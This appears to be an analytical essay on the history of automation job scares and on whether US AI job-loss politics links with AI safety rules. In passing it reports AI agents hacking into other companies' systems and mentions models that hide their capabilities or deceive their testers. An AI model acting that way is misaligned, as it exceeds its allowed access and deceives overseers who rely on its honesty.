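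Congress also set up a national commission on automation, which reported in early 1966. It concluded that machines were eliminating particular jobs but not work in general, and that the main cause of high unemployment had been weak demand. It recommended public jobs for people who could not find work and a minimum income for families, but did not recommend slowing automation. By then unemployment had fallen below 4%, so politicians were under little pressure to act on the report.

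### Robots and the 47% figure

The next scare began in 2013, when Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether computers could do the work of 70 occupations, then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702. Three years later Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the share at 9%. They looked at the tasks that individual workers did, which vary widely within an occupation. For example, a bookkeeper who spends half her week advising clients is harder to replace than one who only keeps the books.

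Neither number was a forecast of job losses, but the higher one alarmed people, and some of them proposed a tax on robots. Bill Gates supported the idea in 2017. The European Parliament voted that year for new rules on who is liable when a robot causes harm, but rejected a robot tax. South Korea reduced a tax break for companies that invested in automation. Newspapers called this reduction the world's first robot tax, although the government was still subsidising the machines.

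American unemployment fell to about 3.5% in late 2019, and a few months later the pandemic became a much more urgent threat to jobs. No major economy seems to have restricted robots in order to protect jobs.

### The dockworkers who sold their veto

In 1960 dockworkers on the American West Coast could obstruct new machinery. Their contract and customs limited the cargo in each load, set the size of work gangs and sometimes required them to handle the same goods twice. In the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), their union gave up most of these restrictions and let employers use labour-saving devices.

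In return, employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, bringing the total to $29 million. The fund guaranteed dockworkers a certain number of paid hours a week if mechanisation reduced their work, but not if a decline in trade did. It could also pay for early retirement. Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* quotes a description of these benefits as protection against "the impact of the machines".

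The union kept some control over how employers used the machines. Loads had to stay within safe limits, and employers could not impose an "onerous" workload on anyone. An employer who introduced a new method had to discuss crew size with the union. If they disagreed, the employer could use its own number while the dispute went through the grievance process, which could end in arbitration. If dockworkers stopped work in breach of the agreement, the fund could lose up to $13,650 a day, roughly what employers paid into it each day.

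The agreement was a weak rule on technology. It ran only until July 1966, and its main effect was to remove old restrictions. It is often remembered as a success for organised labour, and it probably was one for the men it covered, but its guarantees applied only to dockworkers who were already fully registered. People whom the ports would now never hire got nothing.

Later generations continued to resist automation despite the sale. Air Freight News (2023) reported that this resistance was helping to delay a new contract between the same union and employers' association. In the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract*, employers still argue that more productive ports attract more cargo and create more jobs.

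### Norway's right to help design the system

Norway has the clearest example of a lasting rule that unions won. *The Development of Computer Policies in Government, Political Parties, and Trade Unions* (Elgsaas and Hegna, 2009) traces the rule to a 1970 resolution by the Iron and Metal Workers' Union against systems that treated people as a "programmable production factor". The union obtained public research money and hired the Norwegian Computing Center, where the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard led the project.

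Nygaard's group first wrote reports on industrial planning systems, but realised that shop stewards might never read them. In late 1971 it redefined a "result" as something the union did to gain more influence over computers at work. The group wrote a textbook, and union members at four factories then studied their own workplaces. At Kongsberg, for example, they evaluated a new control system.

In 1974 a tyre manufacturer that wanted a new computer system signed what Elgsaas and Hegna call the world's first data agreement. The agreement gave employees the right to information about the system and a part in designing and introducing it. The national union and employers' confederations agreed on a similar framework in 1975. In 1977 Parliament extended the principle to every workplace. Employers now had to keep workers informed about systems for planning and carrying out their work, train them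 to understand those systems and let them take part in the design.

These rules were widely used at first. *Agreements on new technology ‘still few’*, a 1980 newspaper report, says that 90% of Norwegian workplaces had technology agreements. It was reporting a talk by Nygaard, who had good reason to be proud of them. The legal right has lasted. Norway replaced the 1977 act in 2005 but kept almost the same wording about systems at work, and the main agreement between unions and employers still has a supplement on new technology.

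Unions were unusually strong in Norway. About 54% of the labour force belonged to one in 1977, according to *Bargaining and Participation in Norway*, and the largest confederation had close ties to the governing Labour Party. The legislator who steered the law through parliament had been a local leader of the metalworkers.

Fear of unemployment was strong in Norway by 1980, but the original resolution was about workers losing control over how they did their work. The law reflects this, since it lets workers influence a system's design but not reject it, and the employer may still use the system to cut staff. Elgsaas and Hegna argue that computers arrived with little conflict because unions were involved. They may be right, but both had worked at the Computing Center, and Elgsaas sat on the project's steering committee.

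### German works councils

German workers have a stronger but narrower right. Employees in a workplace with at least five staff can elect a works council to represent them. Under a 1972 law, an employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technical equipment designed to monitor how employees behave or perform. If they cannot agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides.

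The courts have read "designed to monitor" so broadly that the rule covers equipment that could monitor people, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. Almost all office software records who did what and when. In 2018 the Federal Labour Court applied the rule even to attendance records in an ordinary spreadsheet.

In 2021 Germany's parliament made it easier for works councils to bring in an outside expert, at the employer's expense, when they have to assess AI. But in 2024 a court in Hamburg ruled that a company could let its staff use ChatGPT without the council's consent, because the staff used private accounts in a web browser and the employer could not see what they did. A works council may therefore have no veto over a program that could replace half the office's staff, even though it can block a harmless one for keeping a log. It can still demand negotiations and usually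 compensation for those who lose their jobs. Fewer than half of private-sector workers in Germany have a works council.

### The Hollywood writers' contract

American film and television writers went on strike in May 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. Harvard Law School's *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) describes their fear that studios would have AI write a first draft and then hire a writer only to revise it, which pays much less. Fortune (2023) reported that the studios said it was too early to negotiate about AI and wanted to wait until 2026. But they agreed to rules in September 2023.

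*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide from the Writers Guild of America, lists the main rules on AI. AI does not count as a writer. A studio must tell writers if it gives them AI-generated material, and it cannot force them to use AI. If it gives someone an AI-generated screenplay to revise, it must treat that person as the first writer.

The last rule removes the studio's financial reason to start with AI. If an original screenplay costs $100,000 and a rewrite costs $40,000, a studio without this rule could save $60,000 by generating a draft with AI and paying a writer to rewrite it. Under the contract, it pays the writer $100,000 either way. But the rule matters only if the studio still wants a human writer, and none of the listed rules requires it to hire one.

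The 2023 contract also left studios free to train AI on scripts they owned, though the union kept the right to challenge this. Under the new contract, studios must notify the union if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system, and the union can ask to discuss payment for writers. The new contract keeps all the 2023 protections and runs until May 2030, according to a summary by WGA (2026). WGA (2026) announced in April that union members had approved it by 4,282 votes to 456.

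The rules have therefore survived one renegotiation, but the scare has not ended, so it is too early to tell whether they will outlast it. AI was also less prominent in 2026 than during the strike. The writers' priority was their health fund, which was short of money partly because the industry had fewer jobs.

### What kept these rules alive?

All four groups of workers were organised before the technology arrived, and each could impose a cost on employers or rely on a law that did, but only the German councils have a true veto.

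| Case | Where the workers' power came from | What happens if workers object | In force in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Coast docks, 1960 | Work rules that slowed new methods | The employer could go ahead while the dispute continued | No, it ended in 1966 |
| Norway, 1975–77 | Strong unions and an allied government | The employer has to involve them but can still decide | Yes |
| Germany, 1972 | A legal right to withhold consent | The employer has to wait for a deal or a ruling | Yes |
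| Hollywood, 2023 | A strike | A writer can refuse to use AI, but the studio can still generate drafts | Yes, until 2030 |

Even well-organised workers can lose their power over technology, because a veto or a strike is much weaker once the employer can do without them. Printers at Britain's national newspapers kept control of typesetting for years after computers had made much of their work unnecessary. In 1986 Rupert Murdoch moved his papers to a new plant that could operate without the printers, and dismissed about 5,500 strikers.

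The surviving rules also apply only to the workplace. A German works council can keep a program out of its own company, but it cannot stop the developer from selling the program to a competitor or building a more powerful version. None of the scares gave a government agency the kind of general power over labour-saving machines that the EPA gained over CFCs.

### Will fear of AI fade too?

The American scares faded mainly because people found work. Unemployment fell from about a quarter of the labour force in 1933 to less than 2% in 1944. Americans largely dropped the subject after 1940, when the war made productivity more valuable, according to an Econlib post on the historian Amy Sue Bix's book about the debate. Unemployment fell again from nearly 7% in 1961 to less than 4% in 1966, and from nearly 10% in 2010 to less than 4% in 2019. Economists had also become more confident that governments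 could create jobs by raising demand.

Training programs also eased the pressure for rules on technology by giving politicians a response that few people opposed. Employers could keep their machines, and unions could tell members that help was coming. By the time anyone could judge whether the training had worked, unemployment had usually fallen for other reasons.

There is good reason to expect the same with AI, since people have often been sure that the latest machines were different. Johnson's secretary of labour thought that the computers of the 1960s had the skills of a high school graduate and would soon take over the service industry. Baker, writing after Donald Trump's election in 2016, reported that computers could already outperform radiologists and that driverless trucks would arrive soon, but hospitals still employ radiologists and most trucks still have drivers.

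This record is short, however. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that a pattern will continue when there is little other evidence. If something has happened in *s* out of *n* cases, the chance that it will happen next time is (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Employment recovered after all three American scares, so the rule gives a 4 ÷ 5, or 80%, chance of recovery next time. Even someone who thought AI was just like earlier machines should therefore allow a one in five chance that jobs would not recover.

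AI also differs from earlier machines in ways that make the record a less reliable guide. A weaver who lost her job to a loom could become a clerk, because the loom could not do office work. An AI system that can do most office work might learn whatever new jobs appear, perhaps faster than people could retrain.

Earlier scares lost force when unemployment fell, but this time Americans are worried even though unemployment is low, so a recovery can't calm them. The fear might instead fade as people get used to AI, if years pass and most people keep their jobs.

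Even if people keep fearing job loss, lasting rules might not follow. About a third of American workers belonged to a union in the mid-1950s, compared with about a tenth now, which leaves far fewer able to win a contract like the Hollywood writers'. During the Depression, a quarter of workers were unemployed and many people blamed machines, but the only national limits on machinery were ones manufacturers had helped write, and they were gone within two years.

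## Do politicians and unions that campaign on AI job loss also back safety rules?

Some do, but they usually pursue jobs and safety through separate measures. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced a bill on testing dangerous AI in September 2025 and, five weeks later, another on reporting AI layoffs, each with a different Democrat. Bernie Sanders links the two issues more closely. Most unions have focused on workplace protections.

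A politician who supports both job protections and AI safety rules may have feared catastrophe all along, so these cases can't prove that worry about job loss leads to support for safety rules. They are better evidence on whether campaigns about jobs can also address safety.

### Hawley's two bills

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, made the clearest attempt to cover both harms in one law with their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, developers would have to submit advanced systems for testing before release or face penalties. The tests would assess the risk of people losing control of a system or using it as a weapon. Legisletter's *S. 2938* reports that the Department of Energy would have 90 days to launch the testing programme and 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent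 oversight. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The department would also study "adverse AI incidents", which the bill defines to include loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure, AI systems that hide their capabilities, and major harm to labour markets.

However, job loss is harder to test for than loss of control. Testers can ask a model to design a pathogen, or watch whether it deceives the people running it. But they can't learn from these tests how many accountants will lose their jobs, because that depends on employers and their customers. The bill would probably do more to prevent catastrophe than to protect workers, unless Congress later used the data to write job protections.

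The bill's supporters could still present it to very different audiences. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Blumenthal said the programme would examine models for threats to "infrastructure, labor markets, and civil liberties". MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post from a research institute that warns of human extinction, welcomed the bill as an "exciting step" against existential risk. A shared remedy might win support this way, but the bill, which went to the Senate's commerce committee, was still only a proposal in February 2026. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

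Hawley's other bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, is only about employment. He introduced it with Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. In a statement from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2025), Hawley cited forecasts that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. The bill would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Unveil Bill Requiring AI Layoff Reporting*, the reports would cover layoffs, hiring and retraining due to AI, as well as positions left unfilled because of it. Counting unfilled positions is sensible, since AI seems to have reduced hiring more than it has caused layoffs, but an employer could easily give another reason for not filling a position.

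Two Democrats and a Republican introduced a House version in June 2026, according to *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (Office of Rep. Steven Horsford, 2026). The Senate version went to the committee that handles labour, while the testing bill went to a different committee. This split makes the two subjects harder to combine, but it also keeps them from competing for the same committee's time.

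Since March 2025, New York has required companies that give the state advance notice of mass layoffs to state on the form whether automation contributed. No company said yes in the first few months, which could mean that AI had displaced few people or that companies did not want to admit it. Print & Promo Marketing's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Transparency on AI-Driven Job Losses* reports a similar worry that unclear definitions and vague corporate language would make the federal bill hard to enforce.

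Governor Kathy Hochul, who announced the question on the form, also signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes to it. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York acted on both job loss and AI safety within a year, though the two measures were independent of each other.

### Sanders and the data centres

Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, has made job loss central to his campaign on AI. In October 2025 his staff on the Senate's labour committee warned in a report that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. They proposed a tax on robots and a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. That December he called for a halt to building new data centres, and in 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a law to stop construction until Congress had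 passed safeguards. None of these proposals has become law. Sanders has also warned that AI could escape human control.

Of these proposals, only the halt to data centres could do much to reduce catastrophic risk, by slowing training. Sanders links job loss to catastrophic risk mainly by blaming both on a few very rich owners, who he thinks will neither share the gains nor act cautiously. Distrust of AI companies could therefore lead his supporters from one worry to the other.

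Other politicians who worry about workers do not want to slow AI down. A proposal from the office of Sen. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, would create a fund, in partnership with industry, to help workers and communities. Its goals are well-paid jobs, more innovation, and affordable power and water. Such a fund could make AI more popular without making the most capable models any safer.

### What have unions asked for?

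California considered a workplace AI bill and an AI safety bill in 2025. The state's union federation sponsored the workplace bill, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss people. The safety bill required the largest developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and protect employees who raised concerns about catastrophic risk. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the safety bill in September and vetoed the workplace bill two weeks later.

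Some unions have supported safety laws directly. In 2024 SAG-AFTRA, which represents actors, urged California Governor Gavin Newsom to sign an earlier and stricter bill on advanced models, but he vetoed it. Actors already had reason to distrust AI because studios could use it to copy their faces and voices.

The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, launched a programme in October 2025 that asks for stronger bargaining rights, better training, limits on harmful uses of AI at work and a role for workers in AI research. Its headline demands do not include tests for whether people could lose control of AI systems. This is unsurprising, since members pay a union to protect them at work, and its officials know much more about employment contracts than about risks such as pathogens.

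Unions and safety campaigners have found it easier to oppose the same policies than to support the same ones. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The plan threatened both rules on automated dismissal and safety laws like New York's, so both groups fought it without having to agree on what states should do. The Senate removed it 99 to 1. The two groups may need this alliance again, because the White House's 2026 framework would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

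British unions helped found the governing Labour Party and still help fund it, which makes Britain a useful test of whether worry about jobs easily leads to support for safety rules. The Trades Union Congress, which represents most British unions, published a draft AI bill in 2024 that dealt only with work. It would have given people the right to human review of important decisions about them and made employers consult staff before using high-risk systems. The government separately promised a law on the most powerful models, but that plan has stalled, and neither measure has passed despite Labour's ties to the unions.

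### The White House Accord

Safety can also get political attention without any help from worry about jobs. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred name for AI. Most of its content is a list of four "layers" of control for companies that train the most advanced models. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes them at length:

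1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do, especially in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to stop them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team to check that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to check them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board to oversee the process and make sure problems are fixed.

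None of the four mentions layoffs, hiring or retraining. The companies signed the Accord after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, which seems to have been the immediate reason for it.

The safety commitments are specific but weak. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that they create no new legal requirements, and Trump called them only "morally binding". The Accord refers vaguely to future laws. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei described the Accord as "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a success in itself. The companies also promised to meet regularly to work out shared safety standards, according to Mascellino.

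Public pressure might have produced something stronger than a voluntary safety pact. In a poll taken about ten days before the signing, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% said slowing AI development would be good, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). But the companies could satisfy some of that demand with audits, which cost them far less than slowing down.

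The administration deals with jobs elsewhere, mostly as a benefit of AI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *The AI Prosperity Compact* says AI will drive demand for new skills and create "high-quality jobs". It also promises more hiring and better career pathways, in a passage that the G20 Research Group (2026) reproduces. Like the Accord, the Compact leaves companies free to develop AI as fast as they choose.

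### Jobs, safety and the midterms

AI companies and their critics spent heavily on the November 2026 elections, but the results are weak evidence of whether voters connect jobs with safety. Two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns, spent most of the money. One, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one national set of rules. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The table shows four of the contests.

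| Contest | AI super PAC spending | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Public First: about $15 million for Alex Bores. Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against him | Micah Lasher |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-centre group: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Annie Andrews (Democrat) |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First's Republican arm: about $274,000 for Pete Ricketts | Pete Ricketts (Republican) |
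| Florida's 25th District, House | Public First's Republican arm: about $857,000 for Scott Singer. Leading the Future's Democratic arm: about $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) |

Bores co-authored the RAISE Act, but his defeat was not necessarily a rejection of safety rules. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Bores thought the spending had drawn more attention to AI.

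In South Carolina, Andrews attacked her opponent as "Data Center Darline". Voters around the country rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats win control of Congress. People who opposed a data centre may also have feared for their jobs, but electricity bills and other local effects were the more obvious complaints.

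None of the winners of these four contests clearly ran on both job loss and catastrophic risk. Public First called its Democratic arm Jobs and Democracy, so its organisers evidently thought jobs would appeal to Democratic voters, but the name does not commit candidates to any policy.

Labour and AI safety campaigners may not support the same candidates. In Nebraska, a network that wanted stronger safeguards preferred Ricketts, possibly because he had sponsored a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. His opponent was Dan Osborn, an independent and former union leader who had helped run a strike at a Kellogg's factory. Someone who mainly cared about workers could easily have preferred Osborn.

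The results are also a poor measure of what the money achieved. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), an analysis by The Intercept found that by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The two networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, 42% of it on Bores. Most Republicans either network backed in the closest races lost, but Democrats did well generally, so many of those Republicans might have lost regardless of AI money.

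### The case against restricting AI to protect jobs

Opponents of job-based restrictions argue that AI will create work as well as eliminate it. *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026), from SCSP, a think tank concerned with American technological competitiveness, says AI can mainly help workers do more rather than replace them. The task force accepts that entry-level jobs have declined in some industries but notes that AI's role is disputed. It also says the country lacks the data to track these changes as they happen. That lack of data is a good argument for waiting before limiting AI at work, and also for a reporting law like Hawley and Warner's.

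Limits could also prevent a lot of growth. If they reduced annual growth from 2.5% to 2.3%, the economy after ten years would be about 1.9% smaller than it would otherwise have been. At today's output of roughly $30 trillion a year, that is about $570 billion, enough to pay more than 11 million displaced workers $50,000 each. Letting AI spread and compensating the people it harms could therefore leave almost everyone better off. But governments might collect the extra tax and spend it on something else.

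Another argument is that restrictions on automation would give China an advantage. If American firms had to keep staff they no longer needed, foreign competitors could undercut them, and some of the protected jobs would disappear anyway. This argument applies less strongly to safety rules. Testing a model for a few weeks before release would slow a developer much less than a ban on automation would slow the economy, and releasing a model first would not make up for a catastrophe it caused.

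A legislator can therefore consistently oppose limits on automation and support strict tests for dangerous models. A bill that combined those limits with testing could lose the votes of legislators who hold this view. Suppose 57 senators support testing, and a bill needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. If adding job protections attracted six more senators but lost four, the bill would fail with 59 votes, while if it lost only two, the bill would pass with 61.

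### Who joins the two agendas?

Of the eight American measures in the table, only two address both jobs and catastrophe, and neither has become law.

| Measure | Jobs | Catastrophic risk | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill | Studies harm to labour markets | Tests models before release | Proposed |
| Sanders's halt to data centres | Could slow displacement | Could slow training | Proposed |
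| Hawley and Warner's reporting bill | Reports layoffs and unfilled posts | Nothing | Proposed |
| New York's layoff notice | Asks about automation | Nothing | In use |
| California's No Robo Bosses Act | Limits automated dismissal | Nothing | Vetoed |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nothing | Safety plans and incident reports | Signed into law |
| California's 2025 safety law | Nothing | Safety plans and incident reports | Signed into law |
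| White House Accord | Nothing | Internal controls and audits | Voluntary |

These eight prominent measures are not a random sample, and the two that combine safety rules with job protections may have stalled because they would require more, not because they mention jobs. Still, the successful safety measures passed without promising to protect jobs. There is also little sign so far that campaigns about AI at work crowd out safety rules, since New York and California both passed safety laws while politicians and unions there were running such campaigns.

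Politicians who combine the two agendas tend to distrust large technology companies, whether they are on the left like Sanders or the populist right like Hawley. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on catastrophic risk, also combined job and safety concerns in a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The statement's preamble listed "human economic obsolescence" alongside loss of control and extinction. The signatories included Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who has often warned about AI and jobs, and scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, whose main concern is losing control of AI.

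People in this coalition can agree that AI companies have too much power and still disagree about almost everything else, including taxes and unions. They could agree on a pre-release testing law more easily than on a robot tax, because they would not have to settle who should pay displaced workers. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump could veto anything they pass, so either law would probably need support from Republicans like Hawley.
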